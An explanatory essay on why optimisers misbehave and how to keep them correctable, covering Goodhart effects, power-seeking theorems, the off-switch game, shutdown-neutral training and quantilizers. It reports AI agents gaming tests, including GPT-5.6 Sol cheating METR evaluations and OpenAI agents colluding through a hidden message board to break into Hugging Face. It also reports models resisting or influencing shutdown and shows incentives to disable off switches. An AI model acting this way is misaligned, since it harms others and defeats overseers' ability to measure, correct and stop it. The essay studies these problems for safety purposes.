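Extremal failures can happen without any random error. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game for points. The boat scored highly by circling through the same few targets, and it never finished the race. A weaker player would have collected points mainly by moving along the course, so its score would have been a reasonable measure of how well it raced. Optimising an objective that leaves something out can likewise help at first and do harm only once the easy gains are gone.

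### How much information a safe objective needs

To prove that a very capable agent will cause a catastrophe, as mentioned in the last section, Marklund and colleagues count the bits of information that a safe objective would have to contain.

In the model, a function r* gives every outcome a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer can't write r* down, so the agent receives an approximation, r̂, which the designer must choose before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each outcome is under each policy, and follows the policy with the highest expected r̂.

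The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures how many bits r̂ carries about the true reward. If the designer sends a message of k bits, it can't be more than k. Marklund and colleagues prove that keeping the average true reward at or above a safety threshold t requires

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/A) × D, where D = t log<sub>2</sub>(t/b) + (1 − t) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

Here b is the average true reward from competently maximising an arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. If nearly all outcomes are bad, b is close to zero, and D grows roughly with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. A stands for attainability, the chance that a capable agent could produce a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the most attainable outcome.

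Dividing by A multiplies the requirement because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If only one restaurant in a hundred will be open when someone visits a city, they need a list of about a hundred good ones to expect to find one open. In the same way, a safe objective has to cover a huge number of contingencies.

With t = 0.5 and b = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If A is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so that takes at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a coding agent that looks after an electricity grid's software. They define an outcome as the full record of future requests, data and logs. Each outcome might take terabytes to specify, and they suppose that the designer would need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

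The terabytes are harder to justify than the multiplication, because they measure the length of a complete description, while D depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about ten bits can pick one out, however long its full description is. The requirement becomes impossibly large only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or each one is very unlikely to be attainable.

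#### Are rewards independent?

The theorem's strongest assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Someone who learned that a blackout in Leeds is terrible could then infer nothing about a blackout in York, or even about the same blackout a minute later. Real preferences are much more regular than this, and reward models are useful because they generalise from one case to similar ones.

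Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version. They divide the outcomes into groups and assume that outcomes in the same group have the same reward, while different groups have independent rewards. The agent can then generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The formula stays the same, except that A becomes the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a particular group.

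They argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible, and each of the agent's actions has only one possible result, then reaching at least one outcome in the group is no easier than reaching a particular one.

This is plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones. For example, a capable agent could reach some outcome in the group "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" in almost any environment, even though any particular log of a year's electricity use is nearly impossible to reproduce. If A is 0.9 instead of one in a million, the earlier requirement of 4 million bits falls to fewer than five. Marklund and colleagues could reply that a group this broad also contains bad outcomes, such as ones where the agent has tampered with the safety tests. The result therefore depends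 on how finely one must divide outcomes before everything in a group is equally good, and nobody has measured that.

The theorem also assumes that people's preferences carry no information about what is possible. But people form their preferences in the actual world and mostly care about things that can happen there, so their preferences do carry some information about what is attainable.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test whether pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would kill everyone. Among other things, its environment would have to allow human extinction and let the agent take almost anything apart. It would also need at least one feature that could let the agent get round restrictions, such as other agents to act through, the ability to copy itself, or restrictions that are themselves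 objects it could interfere with. The model should also be simple enough for experts to solve. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the claim is true, and suspect that no model that simple meets all the other conditions.

Marklund and colleagues' model is solvable but has almost none of the other features. Its outcomes are points with random rewards, so it contains no people, resources or locks. We can use it to work out what follows if nearly all reachable outcomes are bad, but not to find out whether they are.

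#### Less optimisation

Another theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, is about an agent that optimises less. The agent starts from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. A number λ sets how strongly it may favour the policies with higher expected r̂. If λ is zero, it chooses among the starting policies at random.

However little information an objective is allowed to contain, some objective within that limit does better than the starting policies at a suitable λ. The only condition is that some of those policies might really be better than others. Suppose two policies look equally good but one is better. Even an unreliable hint about which one raises the average result, provided the agent doesn't use the hint to justify something completely different.

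The two theorems describe the same rise and fall as the example with data-entry mistakes. An incomplete objective can be useful at low optimisation pressure and become dangerous as the pressure increases. Goldilocks' law shows only that a good objective and a good λ exist, not how to find them or how much an agent would gain.

### Is there a breaking point?

Maier, Maier and David (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025) reach a similar conclusion from the size of the errors instead of the amount of information. They argue that the objective is never exactly what developers want, and that the trained system never fully satisfies the objective, because its network has limited capacity, its data are finite and training stops before the system is perfect.

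Maier and colleagues then use recent mathematical work on how stricter selection on the proxy affects the goal. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, more selection keeps helping. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls to zero, and further selection becomes useless. If the error's tail is heavier still, the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm, sometimes without limit.

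They think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any direction the objective doesn't constrain. Nobody can check this beforehand, since measuring the error would require writing down the true goal. They therefore call for limiting optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting network size.

The argument gives too little support for the step from "nobody can rule this out" to "this is the default". The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues are at least weak evidence that some real reward models are in the favourable case. Maier and colleagues' point about imperfect training also partly weakens their own argument, because a system that never fully maximises its objective may not reach the extremes where the worst results apply. If nobody can find the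 breaking point in advance, it is hard to choose a limit safely below it, but developers can sometimes notice that they have passed it if they keep a separate measure of what they want and don't train on it.

### Early experiments

Two studies from 2022 used such a separate measure. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different strengths on the same flawed rewards. In one simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journey times, but they rewarded the agent for the average speed of all the cars.

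Agents with small networks merged into the traffic, but agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Suppose 19 cars travel at 100 km/h while a twentieth waits. The average speed of all 20 is 95 km/h. If the twentieth car merges and everyone slows to 90 km/h, the average drops to 90, so a reward for average speed favours waiting, even though the stopped car never arrives.

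The change in behaviour was abrupt. Below a certain size, the agents looked well-behaved and making them larger improved both measures, so tests on only the smaller agents would have given no warning of the change.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer from a language model would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored those answers with the large one. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

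When the optimisation consisted of generating n answers and picking the best, the large model's score followed a simple curve:

gain = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It returns to zero when d is 5, equivalent to picking the best of about 200 billion. So the gain can decline slowly, and moderate selection is often well worth using.

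Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, gave a higher peak. In these experiments, over-optimisation depended on how much optimisation was applied, and the size of the model that wrote the answers made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable system always exploits its objective more.

### Frontier agents and their scores

Recent models can look for flaws in a test while they take it. Maier and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers told models to win against a chess program. When reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 inferred that the program was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited weaknesses in the test's software to register a win.

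By mid-2026 this kind of behaviour was making models hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. In June METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. R&D World reports that the model's time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

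| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, excluding the cheating attempts discarded data from some of the most informative tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the highest figure is also beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. A scorer that couldn't detect cheating would have recorded that figure, which is about 24 times the one under METR's usual rule. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, but the finding reflects poorly on the company.

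#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that they did this to steal the test's solutions. METR published an independent investigation in August. According to its opening statement, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

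Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used an unsanctioned message board, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that around 700 took part in the attack. According to METR's reconstruction, their motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

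This motive bears on what trained agents aim at. Knowing how the scorer works reveals which answers it will accept, which is useful to an agent that aims at a high score but would have been no use to one that only wanted to find security flaws. Anthropic's 2024 experiment rarely produced this aim for a high score, even with training that encouraged cheating. The Hugging Face incident suggests that the aim can be much stronger in later systems, at least during a test.

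The evidence is limited because the investigators had little time, concentrated on about a week of activity, and had to infer the motive from records that OpenAI supplied and could redact. METR's opening statement says that, apart from the cases it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the agents' own words aren't always reliable. About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't take part in the attack.

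#### Is greater capability the cause?

These findings show capable agents exploiting their scores, but they don't show that capability is the reason. GPT-5.6 Sol differs from earlier models in its training as well as its strength. Rewarding a model thousands of times for passing automatic tests may teach it to look for weaknesses in tests, and a different company could train an equally capable model that does so less. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, which makes it less likely that the cause is peculiar to OpenAI's training. But those companies use broadly similar methods, so comparing them can't separate the effect of training from that of capability either.

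More capable systems also don't always exploit a score consistently, because some large models make more erratic mistakes on long tasks. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known exploits have been harmless and repairable.

Such repairs can offset a stronger search if they remove flaws fast enough. In the gritting example, suppose the authority cleans up its data so that only one plan in 10,000 contains a gross mistake. Choosing the best-looking of 1,000 plans then yields 2.07 on average, up from 0.84. If the program then compares 10,000 plans, the average falls to about 1.00, and the authority has to clean up its data again.

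## Would such a system let itself be corrected?

The road authority can clean up its data, change a weight or switch the program off, because the program can't affect whether people do these things. A more capable system might be able to. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the word "corrigible" for a system that lets people correct it. According to David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they require such a system to tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes.

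An optimiser with a fixed objective has a reason to resist correction. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the system off first. Its expected utility is 0.9. Disabling the off switch would raise that to 1, so the system should disable it unless doing so reduces its utility by more than 0.1. This doesn't require a survival instinct, because the switch matters to the calculation only by lowering the chance of finishing the task.

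The same reasoning applies to changes in the objective. Suppose a gritting planner's objective leaves out harm to the river, and engineers are about to add it. On a night with a 0.3 chance of ice when the salt would wash off, the corrected planner would leave the road untreated. Under the current objective, that has an expected cost of 3,000, compared with 2,000 for gritting, so the correction adds 1,000 on every such night. If blocking the correction had a lower expected cost than accepting it, the planner would block it, even if it predicted the harm to the fish perfectly.

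The incentive affects behaviour only if the system can predict the interruption and has some action that would prevent it. Google's cooling controller chooses only temperatures and pump speeds, so it can't stop an operator from overriding it. A language-model agent that can run programs and send emails has many more options.

### From one task to almost any goal

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The examples in Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) include staying in operation, keeping one's current goals, and gaining resources, information and intelligence. Most of these are forms of power.

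Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the idea into a theorem in 2021. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any one of three other states, and the four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so an agent that cares mostly about the long run stays on in the other 18. With 99 other states instead of three, it would shut down in 1% of the possible orders.

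The theorem applies to Markov decision processes with a finite number of states, each of which has its own reward. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the definition of a state's power as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from there. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by probability. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

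Turner and colleagues compare two states by the futures the agent can reach from each. Suppose the first state's futures include a copy of the second's, once some states are relabelled. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give more power to the first state as to the second. If the agent can reach each set of futures only through one particular action, choosing the larger set also tends to be optimal. Shutdown usually offers the smaller set because it is a single state the agent can't leave.

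The agent in the theorem follows an optimal policy. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, including strange ones. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, without proof, that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

### Does the theorem predict behaviour?

Thorstad tests the theorem with an example he calls Dreamland, in which designers replace the shutdown state with a huge, inescapable network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep. The theorem then implies that most rewards favour entering Dreamland. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do.

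This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. But it doesn't affect the simple case in which disabling the switch raises expected utility from 0.9 to 1, because that calculation uses the goal the agent actually has.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theorem to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. Training then places no limits on the rewards of states the agent never visited, and in a new situation most of the possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

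He is right that the reward functions aren't equally likely. But generalisation could also make an agent resist shutdown. If developers reward an agent thousands of times for finishing tasks despite obstacles, it may learn to treat a shutdown as one more obstacle. How likely this is depends on the training, so we can't determine it by counting reward functions.

Another gap in the argument is that an agent may not do what would be useful to it. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent would have to care very little about human welfare to disempower everyone for the sake of its other goals. Thorstad thinks language models give some reason to doubt that AI will care so little. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to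 speed up cancer research, it refused on moral grounds.

A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it would behave during a long task. A month after the date on Thorstad's paper, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and they would probably have called that wrong if asked beforehand. But this was far from an attempt to disempower humanity, and Thorstad reasonably demands a separate argument about such extreme behaviour.

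The philosopher Dmitri Gallow agrees that advanced agents may favour keeping their options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options off, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. He also warns that one can make the claim about power true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, every agent has a use for it.

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He imagines an expected-utility maximiser with randomly generated goals, and measures its power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position lets the agent bring about every distribution that another does, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. Staying on is usually such a position compared with being shut down, because an agent that stays on can still choose to do nothing.

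Real choices are rarely that simple. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets it rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of promoting one |
|---|---|---|
| Finds one outcome worthless (0) and the rest perfect (1) | 1 | 5/6 |
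| Finds one outcome perfect (1) and the rest worthless (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't predict which kind of power an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem. His result is more worrying for agents with a real chance of near-total control, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome appeals to almost any maximiser. It predicts much less in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources.

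In experiments using artificial settings, some language models have kept working after a shutdown notice. Researchers disagree about whether the models were trying to stay on or were confused about which instructions took priority.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described a situation in which an optimiser has a reason to keep its off switch. In their off-switch game, a robot's utility is the same as a person's, but the robot doesn't know how much the action it is considering is worth to that person. It can act, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

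Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot defers to someone who always judges correctly, that person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot that disabled its switch and acted would therefore have an expected value 4 lower than one that deferred.

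If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is better than acting while e, the person's chance of being wrong about the action, is below 0.4. More generally, when the robot's probability p that the action is good is at least one half, it should defer while e is below 1 − p, the robot's own chance of being wrong.

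| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Robot defers while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

The more certain the robot is, the less it gains by deferring. At 0.99 confidence, even a perfect judge adds only 0.1 to the expected utility, so the robot won't ask if the delay would lower utility by 0.2. A robot that is certain of both its objective and the action's value gains nothing by deferring.

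Some of this is harmless, because a person who errs more often than the robot would only make its decisions worse. The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose it puts the probability at 0.99 when it should be 0.6, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates a value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. With the correct probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.5.

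*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out another condition, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised themselves. The person's decision is valuable to the robot as information. If the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. For example, an agent that can read its user's emails may find out what the user wants without giving them a chance to say no.

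### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a special case of an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes an assistance game as one in which a person and a robot share the person's reward function, but the robot doesn't initially know the function's parameters and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about them. Assistance games are Russell's main alternative to the standard model, in which people give the machine a fixed objective.

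Suppose the gritting system has no exact figure for how much the council minds salt in the river. It assigns a 0.2 chance to each wash-off doing 3,000 worth of damage and a 0.8 chance to it doing none. On a wash-off night with a 0.3 chance of ice, gritting has an expected cost of 2,000 + 0.2 × 3,000 = 2,600. Leaving the road ungritted has an expected cost of 3,000, so the system sends a lorry.

An official then cancels the lorry. Suppose the system believes officials would do this 90% of the time if the river mattered, and 10% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the river matters rises to

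(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69.

The expected cost of gritting is now about 4,080, so the system's calculation also favours cancelling, and it will leave the road ungritted on the next similar night. An optimiser with a fixed objective would have treated the official as an obstacle.

This works only if the system starts with suitable beliefs. Ryan Carey showed that a system with wrong beliefs about people's rationality or values can remain incorrigible inside an assistance game. Suppose the designers allowed for only two levels of river damage, 0 and 500, when the true figure is 3,000. The system then calculates that gritting costs at most 2,500, which is still less than the 3,000 cost of not gritting. It will conclude that cancelling the lorry is a mistake, however often the official does it. It may also conclude that the official is unreliable, which gives it a reason to avoid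 asking him.

Designers can reduce this risk by allowing for a wide range of values and mistakes, but they can't list every possibility, just as they can't list every consideration for an ordinary objective. Whatever they leave out then affects what the system can learn from people.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that already tries to maximise human utility, and that nobody knows how to build one reliably. This is a serious limitation because people most need an off switch when they have failed to build such an AI. If training accidentally produces an agent that aims to pass tests, it has reason to care what a shutdown request reveals about human preferences only if that helps it pass.

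*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is a human utility function to learn. An assistance game allows for uncertainty about which function a person has, but not about whether they have one. If a council can't rank the rare fish against the village hall, the robot would misrepresent its preferences however long it observed the council. The robot could still learn a great deal about the council's easier choices, so the objection shows a limit of assistance games more than it refutes them.

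Deference doesn't guarantee good results either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. A perfectly obedient system can do a lot of damage before anyone notices and tells it to stop.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Elliott Thornley has proposed a safeguard that doesn't require the agent to share people's goals. He starts from a theorem about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown.

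The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. An agent that respects human wishes may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. A request to stop also suggests that continuing would be harmful. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a general prediction, but it gives little reassurance about an agent that doesn't care what people want.

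In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent may prefer one five-hour trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any five-hour trajectory and any ten-hour one. With some other conditions, POST implies that the agent won't give up anything it values to change how long it runs.

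In an example from Thornley and several colleagues, an agent writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of being shut down after 60,000 steps, when its brief would score 3, and a 35% chance of running for 110,000 steps, when it would score 9. The agent can spend some of its effort on a program that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7.

| | Score if the run is short | Score if the run is long | Expected score |
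|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Influence shutdown | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An ordinary maximiser would influence shutdown because doing so has the higher expected utility, 5.5 rather than 5.1. A POST agent compares the two options separately for each length. Influencing shutdown is worse at both lengths, so the agent doesn't change the probabilities.

#### Training agents to be neutral

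To train such agents, researchers run the same task many times and reduce the reward whenever the agent chooses a run length it has chosen before. In a simplified version, each repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9, so good work on a short run earns 1 the first time, 0.9 the second and 0.81 the third. The agent can't tell which repetition it is in, so it does best by choosing the length at random and then working as well as it can within that length.

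*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested the method on simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then used it on neural networks, in grid worlds where pressing a button delays shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 out of 1 for how evenly they chose between run lengths, while those with the new reward scored about 0.75. In unfamiliar grids, the agents with the new reward also collected 11% to 17% more of the coins available for their chosen run length, possibly because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids.

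The researchers also trained four language models on written choices between shutdown times. They found that the order of the options had affected some earlier results, so they reran this part of the study and published the new figures in October 2026. After training, the models chose between shorter and longer runs much more randomly, even when the longer run offered a better score. This is some evidence of a preferential gap rather than indifference.

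The test with the legal brief was harder because the models had trained only on choices with certain results. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports how often they chose to influence shutdown in tests of this kind:

| Model | Before training | After training with an ordinary reward | After training with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% |
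| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% |

A fully neutral agent would score 0%. The training moved every model toward that score, and the researchers' controls suggest that it did more than add noise. But the models still gave something up to influence shutdown in at least about two-thirds of their answers. When the gain in expected score was small, they did so in 45% to 73% of answers. The test used written answers to imaginary dilemmas, so it doesn't show what the models would do with a real shutdown process.

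#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that neutral agents have a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Suppose an agent in a grid world has two steps left and can get three more steps by pressing a button. A neutral agent chooses between the short and the long run at random, even if it could collect a thousand times as many coins in the long run. The measure of usefulness in these experiments misses this loss because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same length of time.

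Thornley expects the loss to be small in practice, because an agent is rarely certain how long it will run. When every option leaves both short and long runs possible, a neutral agent can choose the one that does well at both lengths. Researchers haven't yet tested this. Some loss still seems unavoidable. For example, a strictly neutral delivery robot wouldn't detour to recharge its battery if the detour reduced its deliveries for each possible length of run.

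The safeguard also has to work when other parts of training fail. If making an agent reliably neutral is as hard as giving it the right goals, neutrality is a poor backup. Thornley thinks neutrality should be easier to train, because the rule is simple and trainers can see exactly how long a run lasted. That is plausible, but the language-model results show that even a simple rule may carry over only weakly to a new kind of choice.

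A neutral agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. A reply in an online discussion of the October results said that POST alone doesn't rule this out. However, exact copies of the agent would be neutral too, and making a capable agent that wasn't neutral would probably take a new training process, which people could watch for. The original agent also wouldn't give up anything to keep this work secret. These points are less reassuring for a language-model agent that can open an account with another company and give its task to a model that nobody trained to be neutral.

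## How can an optimiser be limited without losing what it is good for?

Neutrality about shutdown deals with one kind of bad behaviour. Developers can also restrict which actions an optimiser may take, how hard it searches, what its score rewards, how certain it is of its objective, or how far ahead it plans. Most of these limits reduce performance somewhat, and the loss is usually easier to see than the benefit.

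### Hard constraints

In a constrained Markov decision process, the system looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost among those that keep the expected total of something else, such as pollution, within a limit.

Suppose there are 40 nights each winter when gritting the roads would wash salt into the river. Gritting costs 2,000 a night. On 20 of these nights the chance of ice is 0.5, and gritting prevents an average of 5,000 in crash costs, a net saving of 3,000. On the other 20 the chance is 0.3, and the net saving is 1,000. The council allows salt to wash into the river on an average of 30 nights a winter. The cheapest policy within that limit is to grit on all 20 of the icier nights and toss a coin to decide whether to grit on each of the others.

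No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. The system grits on all 40 nights if the penalty is below 1,000 per wash-off, and on 20 if it is between 1,000 and 3,000.

An optimiser can also accept a finite penalty when it gains more by doing so, as it did on the hospital road when a salt shortage made gritting more expensive. Greater capability can have the same effect as the shortage, because a more capable optimiser finds actions with larger gains. Those gains may exceed a penalty that was large enough to outweigh every gain open to last year's system.

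Many programs solve constrained problems by adjusting the penalty automatically, raising it when the total is over the limit and lowering it when the total is under. If the penalty changes by 20 for each wash-off above or below 30, and a penalty of 900 leads to 40 wash-offs one winter, the penalty rises to 1,100. The next winter has 20 wash-offs, so the penalty falls back to 900. The average is 30, as the council asked, but every second winter exceeds the limit by ten. Meeting the limit only on average may be fine for a river that recovers quickly and useless for limiting explosions.

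#### A test on robots

A constraint also depends on the predictions used to apply it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm, which had to move objects without touching obstacles or human hands. At each step the model proposed up to 75 short movements, a simulator predicted their results, and the program chose the movement with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately put errors into the simulator that made the predictions.

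The program could choose an unsafe movement for two reasons. Sometimes it predicted the violation, but the movement's progress outweighed the safety penalty. This can happen even with perfect predictions, and a hard constraint prevents it. Other times, the program wrongly predicted that the movement was safe.

The researchers then applied a hard filter that rejected every movement predicted to cause a violation. When the predicted positions of objects contained errors, the filtered program still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions if it compared five candidates, and in 161 if it compared 75 candidates in the same situations. A wider search finds more movements that make good progress and wrongly look safe, and no rule based on the same predictions can reject them.

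Without the filter, more search still helped on average, but prediction errors removed about four-fifths of the safety gain. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, averaged over all 60 tasks and three kinds of error. Violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% of attempts, whereas with perfect predictions they fell to 4.5%. In one group of tasks near human hands, however, going from 30 candidates to 75 raised violations from 10% to 18%.

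Khattar and colleagues also tried fitting better weights for safety and progress. In that group, the new weights cut violations at 75 candidates to 4%. Across all the tasks they tested, though, the weights barely helped with one kind of error and worsened both safety and completion with another.

#### What the list leaves out

A constraint rules out only the harms its designers thought of. If the gritting program can choose among de-icing chemicals, a limit on salt will push it towards the others, including any that are worse for fish. Designers can instead permit only actions known to be safe, as Google did when it restricted its cooling controller to a narrow range of settings. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on safer training, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider this sensible for data centres but hard to extend to general-purpose agents. For example, a rule against permanently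 deleting files leaves a computer-using agent many other ways to destroy someone's work.

### Searching less hard

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a weaker kind of optimiser called the quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the work, illustrates the problem using a maximiser that is told to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

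A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans that experienced schedulers tend to produce. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. With q = 1 it imitates the schedulers, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser.

Choosing at random gives a guarantee. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any hidden cost that is never negative,

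expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base.

If the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 0.1. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is, and however poorly the score reflects it.

In an earlier example, one gritting plan in 1,000 contained a data-entry mistake that made its estimated value enormous. If we give each such plan a hidden cost of 1 and every other plan a hidden cost of 0, the base's expected hidden cost is 0.001.

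| q | Chance of choosing a mistaken plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.23 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.72 |
| 0.002 | 50% | 1.19 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.00 |

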